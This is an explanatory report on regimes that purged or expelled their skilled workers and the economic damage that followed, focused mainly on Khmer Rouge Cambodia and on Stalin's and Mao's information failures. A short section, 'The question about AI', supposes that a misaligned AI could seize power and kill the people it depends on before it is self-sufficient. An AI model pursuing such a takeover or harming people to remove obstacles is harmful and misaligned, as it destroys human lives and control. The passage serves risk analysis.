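# Regimes that destroyed their own skilled workforce, and what followed

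## The cases, and why people compare them with AI

Several governments have killed, expelled or terrorised the skilled people their economies depended on. In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that held power from 1975 to 1979, emptied the cities and killed many of the country's teachers, doctors and officials. Stalin's police arrested engineers and managers while the Soviet Union was trying to industrialise rapidly. Nazi Germany drove out or murdered its Jewish scientists and physicians, and Mao's China sent scholars and technicians to labour in the countryside. Older cases include Spanish colonists on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola after 1492, the Spanish crown at home in 1609, and Louis XIV's France in 1685.

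Rulers who destroy their own skilled workforce harm themselves, because armies need food and weapons, treasuries need taxes, and both depend on people who know how to grow, build and repair things. People knew this at the time. Columbus wrote in 1505 that the native people of Hispaniola were the island's wealth, since they tilled the land, fed the Christians and dug the gold. According to a London School of Economics article, the military engineer Vauban complained in 1688 that the Huguenots (French Protestants) fleeing abroad were taking millions of livres with them and speeding the ruin of French trade. Rulers went ahead anyway, or failed to stop, and historians disagree about why.

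In this report, a skilled workforce means the people whose knowledge a particular economy cannot quickly replace, whether or not they have diplomas. They range from engineers and doctors to farmers who know a local irrigation system. A purge is the organised removal of a category of people from their posts by dismissal, arrest, exile or killing. Some regimes removed skilled people this way, while others lost them through expulsion, flight or overwork.

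| Case | Dates | People lost | How | Economic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispaniola | 1492 to about 1550 | The native Taíno, who farmed and mined gold | Forced labour, hunger, uprooting, disease | Gold mining collapsed; many colonists left |
| Spain | 1609–1614 | About 300,000 Moriscos (Muslims made to convert to Christianity, and their descendants), many of them farmers | Expulsion, mostly to North Africa | Output fell in the emptied districts; output per head rose |
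| France | From 1685 | 150,000–200,000 Huguenots, among them weavers, merchants and financiers | Persecution, then flight | Regional losses, their size in dispute |
| Soviet Union | 1928–1933 and 1936–1938 | Engineers, managers and planners | Arrest, labour camps, execution | Industrial growth slowed sharply after 1937 |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Jewish and politically unwanted scientists, doctors and officials | Dismissal, exile, murder | Lasting losses in some sciences; industrial output still rose before the war |
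| China | 1957–1959 and 1966–1976 | Teachers, researchers, technicians and officials | Dismissal, farm labour, prison, beatings | Higher education halted for years; output dipped in 1967–1968 and recovered |
| Cambodia | 1975–1979 | City people, above all the educated | Evacuation, execution, forced farm labour, starvation | Collapse, then a long shortage of teachers and trained workers |

Only some of these rulers set out to get rid of the people they lost. Philip III of Spain did, and ordered the Moriscos onto ships. Louis XIV wanted Protestants to convert, and forbade ordinary Protestants to leave. The Musée protestant, a French museum of Protestant history, lists the penalties as the galleys for men, prison for women and confiscation of property for all. The colonists on Hispaniola still wanted Taíno labour as the Taíno died.

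### Collapse, slowdown and regional loss

Hispaniola and Cambodia are the closest cases to a regime wrecking its own economy. Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, puts the Taíno population of Hispaniola at 60,000 in 1508 and about 26,000 in 1514, and by the middle of the century their communities had disappeared. Gold output peaked around 1510, according to Jacobs (2015), in *Auge y ocaso de la primera sociedad minera de América*, and then fell as labour and deposits ran out. By 1528, according to the history project First Blacks, two royal officials were writing to the king that five of the island's towns had disappeared because the colonists had moved away.

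Elsewhere the damage was smaller or harder to establish. Soviet industry grew by 10–12% a year from 1928 to 1937, but only 2–3% a year from 1937 to 1940. The slowdown was severe, but industry did not shrink, and the purges coincided with rearmament against Hitler. In *Purges and Production*, Katz set out to test which of the two caused the slowdown. In *The Industrialisation of Soviet Russia*, Davies, Harrison and colleagues (2018) attribute part of the 1937 slowdown to the repressions, and describe how the state's ability to plan the economy broke down under the purges and then recovered during 1938.

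In France the loss was regional. The refugees made up about 1% of the population, but Nîmes lost 12% of its people within a few years, Metz 15% and Sedan 20%. In *France's Economic Wound*, Diebolt and Huesler (2025) used Protestant baptism registers to measure where the Huguenot population had shrunk. They found that a fall of about 20% in baptisms was associated with 5.8% less industrial employment in 1839, a century and a half later. By contrast, the research in the LSE article found that the exodus had no significant effect on which localities had a textile industry in 1708. These findings can both be true, because a town that lost half its weavers would still count as a textile town, and most Huguenots never left.

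Of these cases, the Morisco expulsion fits least well with the expectation of economic ruin. Valencia lost nearly a third of its inhabitants, yet Chaney and Hornbeck (2016), in *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era*, found that output per head rose in the districts the Moriscos had left, even as total output fell. When land is the scarce resource, a smaller population has more of it per person. Ardit (2009), in *The expulsion of the Moriscos from the Catalan Countries*, goes further and argues that Valencia's capitalist economy grew faster afterwards. Ardit also notes that historians have disputed the question for generations, with strong ideological loyalties on both sides.

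Many of the victims were farmers and miners, including nearly all of those on Hispaniola. In Livi Bacci's simple model of the first years of the conquest, the Europeans' own output is zero. They ate what the Taíno grew. A Taíno farmer with no schooling was therefore as hard for the colony to replace as a metallurgist was for Stalin, at least until it could force someone else to do the work.

### Human capital and tacit knowledge

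Economists use the term human capital for the knowledge, training and health that make people productive. They call it capital because people spend time and money on it now for a return later, as a firm does when it buys a machine. A government can confiscate a factory and keep running it, but it loses the chief engineer's knowledge if it shoots the engineer or drives them abroad.

Replacing a skilled workforce takes years, and money shortens the wait only a little. In The Cambodia Daily's *Generation gap*, Shyam Bajpai, then the Asian Development Bank's country director in Cambodia, asked whether a 26-year-old born just after the Khmer Rouge fell could stand in for the educated 40-year-old the country might have had.

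Part of human capital is tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by practice and never fully write down. A manual gives the settings for a blast furnace, but it doesn't teach anyone to tell when the furnace is about to go wrong or which supplier is lying about the coal. People learn this by working beside someone who already knows, so a regime that kills one generation of practitioners also removes the next generation's teachers. *Legacy of Khmer Rouge on skill formation in Cambodia* describes how the killings left far fewer middle-aged and educated people, so that the children of the post-war baby boom struggled to find qualified teachers at school or experienced mentors at work.

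### Why losing a few people can cost so much

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gave economists a reason to expect that a purge of three specialists in every ten would reduce output by far more than the proportional loss, which is three-tenths if nobody replaces them and less if the replacements are half as good. The theory is named after the O-ring seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather at launch made those seals malfunction.

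Kremer imagines a product that takes *n* linked tasks to make. Each task has a quality *q*, the share of the product's full value that survives the way the worker does that task. A *q* of 0.95 can describe a worker who is perfect 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or one who always takes 5% off its value. The central assumption is that these qualities multiply:

output = *k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*

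Here *k* is the capital in use, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone did every task perfectly. If capital and the number of tasks are fixed, output depends only on the product in the brackets.

If a firm's output depends on ten tasks, each done right 99% of the time, the firm gets 0.99^10, or about 90%, of full output. Suppose a purge then replaces the people in three of the tasks with novices who get it right half the time. The other seven workers still preserve 93% of the value, but the three novices cut that to an eighth, leaving about 12% of full output. If output depended on the average quality of the tasks instead of the product, it would fall only from 99% to 84%.

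Two features of Kremer's model matter for the historical cases. First, more workers cannot make up for less skilled ones within a single chain of production. Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Second, a loss of quality in some tasks lowers the reward for skill in the others. In Kremer's example, halving quality in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%. The gain from doing any of the remaining tasks better also falls by 75%, because good work now goes into a product that someone else will probably spoil. People then have less reason to train, so the economy's stock of skill shrinks further even if the regime arrests no one else.

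Longer chains are more fragile. If every worker slips from 99% to 95%, a product with three tasks still has 86% of its maximum value, but one with a hundred tasks falls from 37% to under 1%. An economy of small farms has short chains and an aircraft industry has very long ones, which is one reason to expect a purge of Soviet engineers to do a different kind of damage from an expulsion of Valencian peasants. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) adds the links between firms. When a power station fails, so do the factories that buy its electricity, and then their customers.

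The model shows how large the damage could be, but does not measure what happened in any country. Its harshest result depends on assuming that nobody can work around a badly done task, and real managers often can. They import the missing part, simplify the design, or do the job themselves, as McDonald's did in Russia when it could not buy good enough beef and arranged its own production. Kremer points out that trade restrictions do so much harm partly because they prevent such workarounds. A regime that terrorises its specialists and also shuts its borders loses both their skill and imports, the easiest substitute for it.

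### Five explanations

If the cost could be so high, why did rulers accept it? Five answers compete:

1. **They thought the skill unnecessary.** The Khmer Rouge believed that willing peasants with the right politics could do what engineers and doctors had done.
2. **Nobody told them of the damage.** An official who fears arrest has good reason to send up cheerful figures.
3. **They put other aims first.** Racial doctrine, religious unity or a ruler's own safety could outweigh any loss of output.
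4. **They counted on replacements.** Colonists on Hispaniola turned to enslaved Africans. Stalin, in the judgement of Davies and colleagues, was convinced that younger, Soviet-educated staff would give the economy a new impulse.
5. **They believed they could protect the few they needed.** A regime might shelter its weapons scientists and terrorise everyone else.

More than one explanation can hold in the same country, and the Soviet Union offers evidence for several. The explanations differ most in what would have changed the ruler's mind. Accurate reports might have stopped a ruler who did not know how much damage he was doing, but not one who knew and thought it was worth it. Early in 1937 the Soviet minister for heavy industry sent commissions to look for sabotage at industrial sites. They found well-built plants and honest mistakes. He passed the findings to Stalin, but the arrests went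 on, so missing information cannot fully explain the Soviet case.

### The question about AI

People who study the risks of advanced AI are interested in these cases because they worry that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could gain the power to remove people who stood in its way. If it still ran on chips, electricity and repairs that people supply, killing them would also destroy the system. It might kill them anyway before it was self-sufficient, meaning that it controlled enough machinery to keep running and multiplying if every human died. Stalin and the colonists of Hispaniola also depended on their victims. Kremer's arithmetic, which *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages* applies to the economics of AI, suggests how such a system might misjudge its position. If it did seven of ten linked tasks perfectly and the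 other three only half as well as the people it had removed, it would be left with an eighth of full output. It might also foresee that loss and go ahead regardless.

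## Rulers who thought skill was unnecessary: Cambodia, 1975–1979

The Khmer Rouge, who called Cambodia Democratic Kampuchea, came closer than any other rulers in these cases to believing they could do without trained people. *A History of Democratic Kampuchea (1975-1979)* (Dy, 2007) records one of their slogans: "Study is not important. What's important is work and revolution." In another, they told young people that anyone who wanted a baccalaureate, the French school-leaving diploma, would have to get it at a dam or a canal.

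The leaders were better educated than their slogans suggest. Pol Pot, the party secretary, had gone to Paris on a scholarship but failed to earn a degree. Khieu Samphan, the head of state, had a doctorate in economics from Paris. *An Economic History of Cambodia in the Twentieth Century* (Slocomb, 2010) quotes his recollections, in which he grants that Cambodia would later need more advanced technology but adds that "our technicians and scientists should first forge themselves in the mass movement."

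Khieu Samphan also explained how the leaders meant to run the economy. The party would work out a correct line and set clear targets, and everyone would throw themselves into the work. If the country still fell short after fifteen years, the fault would lie with the party's leadership and not with outside conditions. His evidence was the civil war of 1970–1975, in which the Khmer Rouge had beaten the American-backed Khmer Republic by this method. He thought peacetime would be easier. But running an oil refinery leaves much less room for error than fighting a guerrilla war.

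The state planned to sell rice abroad to pay for everything else, including machinery and ammunition. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Pol Pot as saying in 1978, "If we can have rice, we can have everything." He also named the absence of wages as a source of capital.

### Three tons per hectare

In mid-1976 the party launched a Four-Year Plan for 1977–1980, with a central target of three tons of paddy (unhusked rice) per hectare on average. According to Slocomb, Cambodian fields had averaged 1.3 tons in 1968–69. Farmers who had both irrigation and fertiliser got 2 to 2.5 tons, but only about 3% of the rice land had irrigation and 10% had fertiliser. The planners therefore wanted the average field to yield more than the best fields had before the war. Dy describes a higher target of six to seven tons for the best land, while Slocomb describes a target of that size for the whole country,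 counting two or three harvests a year.

Earlier governments had also wanted to modernise farming and irrigate the fields, but Slocomb judged the "paranoid haste" to be new. In June 1977 the Communist Party of Kampuchea's *Honorary Red Flag Letter to the Central Committee, 1977* demanded three to six tons per hectare "without fail" and promised awards for any surplus.

The plan depended on that yield. In Dy's account, the planners divided the crop into four parts: food, seed, a reserve, and the largest part, for export. Each person was to get 312 kilograms of rice a year. Cambodia had about 2.4 million hectares of rice land before the war and a little over 7 million people in 1975, so three tons per hectare would have produced about a ton of paddy (unmilled rice) per person, while the pre-war yield would have produced only about 440 kilograms. If the planners meant paddy, the ration would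 have taken under a third of the harvest they expected, but about 70% of a pre-war one. If they meant milled rice, which weighs some 40% less than the paddy it comes from, a pre-war harvest could not have covered the ration even with nothing set aside for seed or export.

### From the cities to the rice fields

The Khmer Rouge began to empty Phnom Penh within hours of capturing it on 17 April 1975. Witnesses quoted in the Phnom Penh Post's *Twenty year reflections* said soldiers ordered people out, telling them that the Americans were about to bomb the city and that they would be away for three days. About two million people were living in the capital, most of them refugees from the war in the countryside. Three days later only a few thousand remained, made up of senior party figures and the workers and technicians the Khmer Rouge had exempted because they needed them to keep the water and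 electricity running.

The Khmer Rouge then abolished money. They had already had new banknotes printed in China but never issued them. Pol Pot explained that the revolution had no experts who understood the international monetary system, so the Americans could easily sabotage the currency.

The regime shut the universities and secondary schools. Some districts gave young children lessons in reading, arithmetic and revolutionary songs, and the teachers were often peasants who could barely read. Other districts had no schooling.

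The killing of the old elite also began at once, starting with the soldiers, officers and officials of the Khmer Republic. An introduction to the priest François Ponchaud's account of the period, on a Fordham University history site, says that being able to speak a Western language was enough to get a person killed. People from the cities became "new people", with fewer rights and usually less food than the "base people" who had lived under the Khmer Rouge during the war. Cadres told them: "To keep you is no gain; to lose you is no loss." Many educated people tried to survive by passing as ordinary labourers, so the country lost the use of their skills even when they lived.

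Poor peasants with no technical training took over the few factories still working in Phnom Penh. In some places this worked well enough. The historian Michael Vickery found that peasants replaced the experienced workers at a factory in Battambang in 1976, and that it otherwise ran normally past 1979. The factory processed jute, a coarse fibre used for sacks. The doctrine was least wrong about simple work like this, which a newcomer can learn quickly on a machine that is already running.

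In the countryside, brigades of thousands built dams, reservoirs and canals day and night, with few engineers left to design them. Pol Pot claimed in 1978 that these works watered 700,000 hectares, almost ten times the irrigated area of 1968. Planners also redrew the rice fields as a grid of one-kilometre squares, each split into one-hectare plots, hoping to farm them with machines one day. But rice output in the northwest, the country's main rice-growing region, seems to have halved.

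Slocomb's explanation mainly concerns farmers' tacit knowledge rather than diplomas. Cambodian rice farmers had learned to adjust to small differences in soil, slope and rainfall, which no ministry had recorded how to do, and officials imposed one set of methods on all of them. The regime regarded these farmers as the backbone of the revolution and had not set out to get rid of them. It kept them in the fields but stopped them from using what they knew.

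The state then took much of the rice people grew. Survivors from many places remembered trucks carrying it away. A Cambodian farmer normally eats about 700 grams of rice a day, but the American diplomat Charles Twining concluded from interviews with refugees that many people were living on 250 grams or less between 1975 and 1977. Early in 1977, hungry villagers in Chikreng, in Siem Reap province, revolted. A year later, Pol Pot told visiting Yugoslav journalists that the country had enough rice to feed its people and export some. No reliable harvest figures exist for these years, but foreign observers thought the crops of 1975–76 and 1977–78 were better than they had expected. This suggests that people starved partly because the state took food the country had grown.

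### Who died

Survivors had long reported that the Khmer Rouge singled out educated and urban people, but early attempts to measure this relied on whichever refugees and households researchers could reach. *The Long-Term Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia* (De Walque, 2004) instead used a nationally representative survey from 2000. Interviewers had asked 15,557 women aged 15 to 49 when each of their brothers and sisters was born, whether each was still alive and, if not, when they had died. The questions were meant to measure deaths in childbirth, but the answers also provided a record of 78,852 siblings, many of whom had lived through the 1970s.

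The survey did not ask how educated the dead had been, so de Walque inferred their background from that of the sister who answered. A woman who had spent her childhood in a town probably came from an urban family, and one who had reached secondary school before 1975, when few Cambodian girls did, probably came from an educated family.

| Background of the surviving sister | Siblings who died, 1975–1979 | Brothers | Sisters |
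|---|---|---|---|
| Rural childhood | 8.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| Urban childhood | 14.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| No secondary schooling | 10.7% | 14.7% | 6.8% |
| Some secondary schooling | 16.4% | 25.5% | 8.0% |

A quarter of the brothers of educated women died. This reversed the pattern in most poor countries, where educated and urban people live longer than others. The gap by education was large only in urban families, where 22% of the siblings of educated women died, compared with 14.5% of the siblings of other women. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable in rural families and among sisters.

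These rates are much too low. A family that the Khmer Rouge wiped out had no sister left to interview in 2000, and a family that lost most of its children was less likely to have one. When de Walque compared the results with the demographer Patrick Heuveline's reconstruction of the whole population, the sibling method had captured only 28% to 65% of the deaths, depending on age and sex. The differences in the table are probably too small as well, since the worst-hit families are the most likely to be missing.

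The figures support the claim that the regime targeted educated people, but they do not show why. Educated men were also the most likely to have served the defeated republic as officers or officials, so the Khmer Rouge might have killed them as enemies, regardless of how it viewed their skills. City people of every age, including children, died at higher rates, which points to forced marches, hunger and unfamiliar field labour as well as execution. The gap by schooling appears mainly among adults and is harder to explain by hardship alone. However, Slocomb cites research by Penny Edwards on Cambodia's ethnic Chinese, in which the dialect group that had dominated trade and big business lost a smaller share of its people than the other Chinese groups. If the regime had been hunting down everyone with a commercial background, this group should have lost the largest share.

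Heuveline's central estimate is 2.2 to 2.8 million excess deaths between 1970 and 1980, a period that includes the civil war and the fighting of 1979. He does not rule out a total as low as 1.2 million or as high as 3.4 million. In de Walque's data on siblings, most of the excess deaths fell between late 1974 and early 1980. For the Khmer Rouge years alone, Slocomb gives about one million deaths, a figure she calls "loose", and Dy gives nearly two million.

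### The refinery at Kampong Som

The oil refinery at the port of Kampong Som was a harder test than farming of the idea that commitment could replace training, because even a badly run farm can produce some food. The French oil company Elf had opened the refinery in 1968 in partnership with the Cambodian government. It stood idle through the civil war, and American aircraft strafed it in May 1975. Later that year China agreed to repair and enlarge it, and planned to finish in 1980. Mertha (2012), in *Surrealpolitik*, reconstructs what happened next from interviews with retired Chinese technicians and records of their meetings.

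Between 16 August and 28 September 1977, the security police arrested about two dozen people who worked at the refinery, the port and the power units. The police sent them to S-21, the party's torture prison in Phnom Penh, and killed them. Most were port group chiefs, their deputies and soldiers. The regime itself had put or kept these people in their posts, so a hunt for traitors can explain their deaths, but a low opinion of old-regime engineers cannot. Their Chinese colleagues heard only that someone had disappeared or had been too friendly with Vietnam. The refinery's original director also stopped coming to work.

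When the Chinese team leader needed something from the Cambodian side, he or she asked a nineteen-year-old manager. Appointing managers this young was policy, not a side effect of the purge. The party gave important jobs to teenagers throughout the country because they were too young to have a compromising past.

On paper, about 400 labourers worked at the site. According to one technician, most were girls without proper equipment, and the number who turned up kept changing. Cambodians who spoke Chinese could not translate oil-refining terms. China had planned to send 446 people, mainly managers and specialists, but had to send skilled workers as well. Equipment that reached the port could take a month to travel the short distance to the refinery. One technician compared the job to "fighting a war on the bottom of the ocean". In December 1978, three years into the agreement, the Chinese embassy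 still did not know whether Cambodia's industry committee or its power committee was in charge of the refinery.

This looks very like Kremer's chain of linked tasks. The Chinese engineers knew how to build a refinery, but they could do little without interpreters, transport, steady labour or a Cambodian official with the authority to make decisions. The fit is imperfect, though, because Mertha puts much of the blame on the bureaucracy in China, which sent supplies late and assigned some poorly qualified staff. At one point the team ran out of pencils and used nails. On 22 December 1978 the team's leaders were still reporting shortages, and three days later Vietnam invaded. The refinery had not yet missed its deadline, but it was nowhere near ready to operate.

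### Self-reliance with Chinese help

In public the regime claimed to be building the country through self-reliance. Yet from 1975 to 1978 Cambodia imported about $186 million of goods from China, roughly four times the $45 million or so it sold there, according to Chinese trade statistics reproduced in *Kampuchea-China Economic Relations as Indicated by Official Democratic Kampuchea Records* (Heder and Pheana, 2026). It ran a deficit every year, the largest being $55 million in 1977. The Chinese figures may count free aid as exports, so Cambodia did not necessarily owe the difference.

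The leaders hid the country's dependence on China from their own party. They kept the ledgers in the secret files of the commerce committee. *Revolutionary Flag*, a magazine that only party members could read, sometimes discussed problems more frankly than the radio did, but its editors left out the details of aid and trade. Ordinary members therefore had no way to learn the extent of the dependence, and the leaders were free to exaggerate their success.

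The Khmer Rouge leaders did not think skill was useless. They arranged for Chinese engineers to rebuild a refinery and for Chinese specialists to work on rubber plantations and at the main airport, and they put a former dean of the medical faculty in charge of health. They believed that Cambodia could do without most of the trained people it already had, because foreigners would fill the worst gaps until loyal young peasants had learned the work. On this reading, the Khmer Rouge also counted on replacements but badly underestimated how long it would take to train them.

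### War, bombing and collective farms

It is unclear how much of the collapse came from the loss of skilled people, because civil war and American bombing had already brought the economy to a virtual standstill when Phnom Penh fell. Shells and bombs had wrecked roads, villages and plantations, and American airlifts of rice had been feeding the capital since February 1975. Many specialists had also left before the Khmer Rouge arrived. Slocomb reports that they included more than 200 doctors, almost half the country's total, and she doubts that a regime so dependent on manual labour would have destroyed its health service on purpose.

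The war explains why the Khmer Rouge started from such a low point, but not why things got worse under them. Estimates put the last wartime harvest at 2.2 million tons, against about 3.3 million in a good year before the war. But city evacuees and established villagers reported that serious hunger began after the decisions of 1976, more than a year after the civil war ended.

Collectivisation is a better rival explanation. In 1976 officials took over the remaining private livestock and the family vegetable gardens, and late that year they made people in most places eat in communal kitchens. Families lost the food they had fallen back on in bad times, along with any reason to work harder than they had to.

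Events after 1979 help to separate these causes. The next government also tried to organise farmers into groups, but most of them soon went back to working in their own way. Rice yields were already 1.16 tons per hectare in 1980 and reached 1.36 in 1989, about the pre-war level, although the country was still desperately short of trained people. Industry did much worse, with more than 40% of plants still out of action in the mid-1980s and the rest short of materials and power. Coercion and bad orders probably did most of the damage to rice farming, while the loss of specialists probably did more harm in medicine, schools and industry. Donald Grasse compared villages in a more direct attempt to isolate the effect of the violence.

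Slocomb thinks the regime's policies might eventually have produced some kind of self-reliant state, perhaps like North Korea, if the party had not turned on itself and attacked Vietnam. That is speculative, but economic failure alone did not bring the Khmer Rouge down.

### The invasion and the missing specialists

The purges of 1977 and 1978 reached deep into the party and the army. Some officials, including Heng Samrin and Hun Sen, escaped to Vietnam and joined a front against Pol Pot. Khmer Rouge troops were also raiding Vietnamese territory. In the last week of December 1978 the Vietnamese army and the front crossed the border in force. They took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979, and the regime fell without having reversed course. Slocomb treats the ease of the invasion as proof that the regime's economic policy had failed, though Vietnam also had massive Soviet funding, and the Khmer Rouge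 had been killing their own commanders.

Heng Samrin's new government found at most 55 doctors who had trained before 1975. Somewhat more than 200 had stayed when the others left, so about three in four of those had died or fled. Almost half of the survivors had gone to the refugee camps in Thailand by 1981. When the medical faculty reopened in 1980, 728 of its 3,400 students came back. Many of the merchants, teachers and civil servants who reached Thailand early eventually settled abroad, so Cambodia kept losing educated people after the killing stopped.

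Foreigners filled some of the posts. By June 1982 there were 248 Soviet specialists in six ministries, and many more Vietnamese. The government filled other jobs with whoever it could find, and its first literacy campaign relied on 33,597 volunteer teachers, many of them barely literate. De Walque found that people who had been teenagers in 1975 had less schooling than those born before or after them, and the gap was widest among men. The University of Phnom Penh did not reopen until 1988, and many of its students were still finishing secondary school in evening classes.

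## Rulers who were not told: how terror distorts information

When Pol Pot told visiting journalists in 1978 that Cambodia had rice to spare, he may have believed it. The officials who sent him harvest figures had watched their colleagues disappear, and the regime could treat a poor harvest as sabotage. Perhaps other rulers also wrecked their economies because nobody dared to tell them what was happening.

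Ignorance can explain the rulers' behaviour only if fear kept people from reporting the damage and the rulers would have been willing to change course had they known. The evidence that fear silenced people is much stronger than the evidence that the rulers would have been willing to change course.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its usual name, the dictator's dilemma. A ruler can make people praise him but cannot find out whether they mean it (Wintrobe, 1998, *The Dictator's Dilemma*). One of Wintrobe's examples is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent Nero every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen.

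Frightened subjects will praise a ruler whether or not they support him, because honesty may get them killed. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from what they tell him, so Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist leader, learned this in December 1989, when he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting the cheers he had heard there in 1968. The crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

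Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned the idea into a model. A popular ruler always hears cheers. An unpopular one hears them with probability *q*, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. If *p* is the chance that the ruler is popular, judged before the crowd gathers, then after hearing cheers he should revise it to:

chance that he is popular = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

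Suppose *p*, the chance that a crowd is content, is 40%. In a mild regime, where one discontented crowd in ten pretends to be happy, cheering raises that chance to 87%. In a harsh one, where nine in ten pretend, cheering raises it only to 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from it.

Repression also protects the ruler, because a large police force can put down a revolt easily. Gehlbach and colleagues therefore doubt that a harsher regime is always less secure. In their model, the most repressive rulers send out the police whether or not there is a threat. Some moderately repressive rulers take the risk of assuming that public support is sincere, do not send out the police, and are occasionally overthrown.

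The same formula applies to harvests if we replace the popular ruler with a good harvest and the crowd with an official's report. But a ruler who applied it would stop believing good news from frightened officials. Terror can make reports worthless without making anyone trust them. A ruler who does trust them either has misjudged his officials or has some reason to prefer what they tell him.

Stalin distrusted what people told him, and it made him more violent. Harrison (2010), in *The Soviet Union after 1945*, follows the economic historian Paul Gregory in arguing that Stalin knew he had enemies but could not identify them, since everyone professed loyalty. He relied on poor clues such as class origin and old friendships, and had far more people killed than he thought were disloyal, hoping to catch the real enemies among them. The dead included tens of thousands of talented managers, engineers,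 artists and officers. After the German invasion of 1941, people under occupation had to choose a side. Harrison argues that this gave Stalin better information, which let him kill more selectively after the war.

### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran studied how people hide their opinions from each other as well as from the ruler. He called this preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition of it as choosing to express a public preference that differs from the private one.

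Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. People who disliked their governments kept quiet, and because others seemed content, they thought an uprising was hopeless. Once enough of them lost their fear, opposition could grow very quickly. The governments had tried to find out what people thought. The Czechoslovak government ran opinion polls, but warned researchers not to show the results even to their friends.

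An engineer who thinks a target is impossible may hear every colleague praise it and begin to doubt their own judgement. Even an engineer who remains confident learns that they would be alone in speaking up. The people who could have confirmed the problem never discuss it with each other, so the ruler loses more than one honest report.

### Why an insecure ruler prefers mediocre ministers

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin found another reason why rulers end up badly informed. According to Gehlbach, their *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) was the first model of how autocrats trade competence for loyalty. In the model, a minister must decide whether to join a plot against the ruler. A capable minister knows when to betray the ruler because he can judge whether the plotters are strong enough to win. Betrayal is too risky for a mediocre minister, who can't judge this.

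Suppose a year in power is worth 100 to the ruler if a capable minister runs the economy, and 80 if a mediocre one does. Suppose also that no plot can succeed without the minister, and that the capable minister joins any plot that can succeed, while the mediocre one never dares to.

| Chance of a plot that could win | Value to the ruler of a capable minister | Value to the ruler of a mediocre minister |
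|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 80 |
| 20% | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 60 | 80 |

A ruler hires the capable minister unless he faces more than a 20% risk, in which case he hires the mediocre one. If losing power also means losing his life, and he counts that as a further loss of 100, he switches to the mediocre minister at a risk of 10%.

These numbers are invented to show the logic. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's two authors called it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea but not for precise estimates.

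The ruler in this example knowingly gives up a fifth of his output to stay safe. His ignorance comes later, because a minister chosen mainly for his poor judgement is unlikely to notice that a harvest figure is impossible, however honest he is.

### China, 1957–1961

The Great Leap famine in China is the strongest case for the view that terror keeps governments uninformed, because researchers can trace how false reports led to deaths. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) describes the sequence.

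Under the Hundred Flowers policy, Mao encouraged people to criticise the Communist Party. Educated people responded with far more complaints than he had expected, about repression, hasty reforms and the lack of democracy. In June 1957 the party launched the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which had branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" by the time it ended in 1958. The party took away their jobs and sent them to labour camps and collective farms. Schoolteachers were among the main targets, and in one set of about 10,000 victims, between 37% and 48% worked for the government. Officials often labelled people rightists for criticising the party's policies, above all its policy of taking grain from farmers.

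In 1958 Mao started the Great Leap Forward, a drive to raise farm and industrial output rapidly. Local officials competed to announce record crops, which people called "satellites" because the claimed yields were sky-high. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, printed hundreds of articles celebrating them. Reported national grain output was 88% too high in 1958 and 59% in 1959.

The state then collected grain based on these reports. It required local officials to hand over 80–90% of the surplus, which it calculated from the harvest they had claimed. From 1957 to 1959, actual output fell by 13% while the amount the state collected rose by 40%. If a village harvested 100 tons in 1957 and gave up 25, then under the national trend it would have harvested 87 tons in 1959 and given up 35. It would have kept 52 tons instead of 75.

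Officials who could not find the grain they had promised accused farmers of hiding it. They ransacked homes, interrogated heads of households and withheld rations, and about 30 million people died.

To find out whether the purge had contributed, He and Wu collected the number of victims in 1,389 counties from local histories. They compared a county at the upper quartile, with 226 victims, to one at the lower quartile, with 55. During the Leap, the county with more victims was about 11 percentage points more likely to leave its people with less than 165 kilograms of grain each, roughly the amount needed to survive. Its expected death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand, compared with 26 in the other county. He and Wu found no such relationship for two earlier campaigns of repression that were unrelated to grain policy.

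A second test used the front line in the civil war that the Communists won in 1949. Counties just south of the line, which the Communists took later, had more purge victims in 1957–1958 than those just north of it, and more deaths in 1960. Before the purge the southern counties had kept more of their grain than the northern ones, but afterwards they kept less. This test isolates the effect of the purge only if the later takeover did not raise deaths in some other way. For example, newer local governments might have been keener to impress Beijing even without a purge.

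The link from purges to false reports is the weakest part of the evidence. Counties with more victims were more likely to have a record yield reported in the *People's Daily*, but the gap between the two quartile counties was only about two percentage points, and one version of the estimate was barely significant. He and Wu also found no sign that the purge had led to more turnover among county party secretaries, which counts against the idea that Mao had replaced able local leaders with loyal mediocrities. Most officials kept their posts, and they had seen what happened to critics.

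Ambition may have had the same effect as fear. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. Kung and Chen reported that excess grain collection was about 3% higher under the alternates, corresponding to about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. They calculated that political rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

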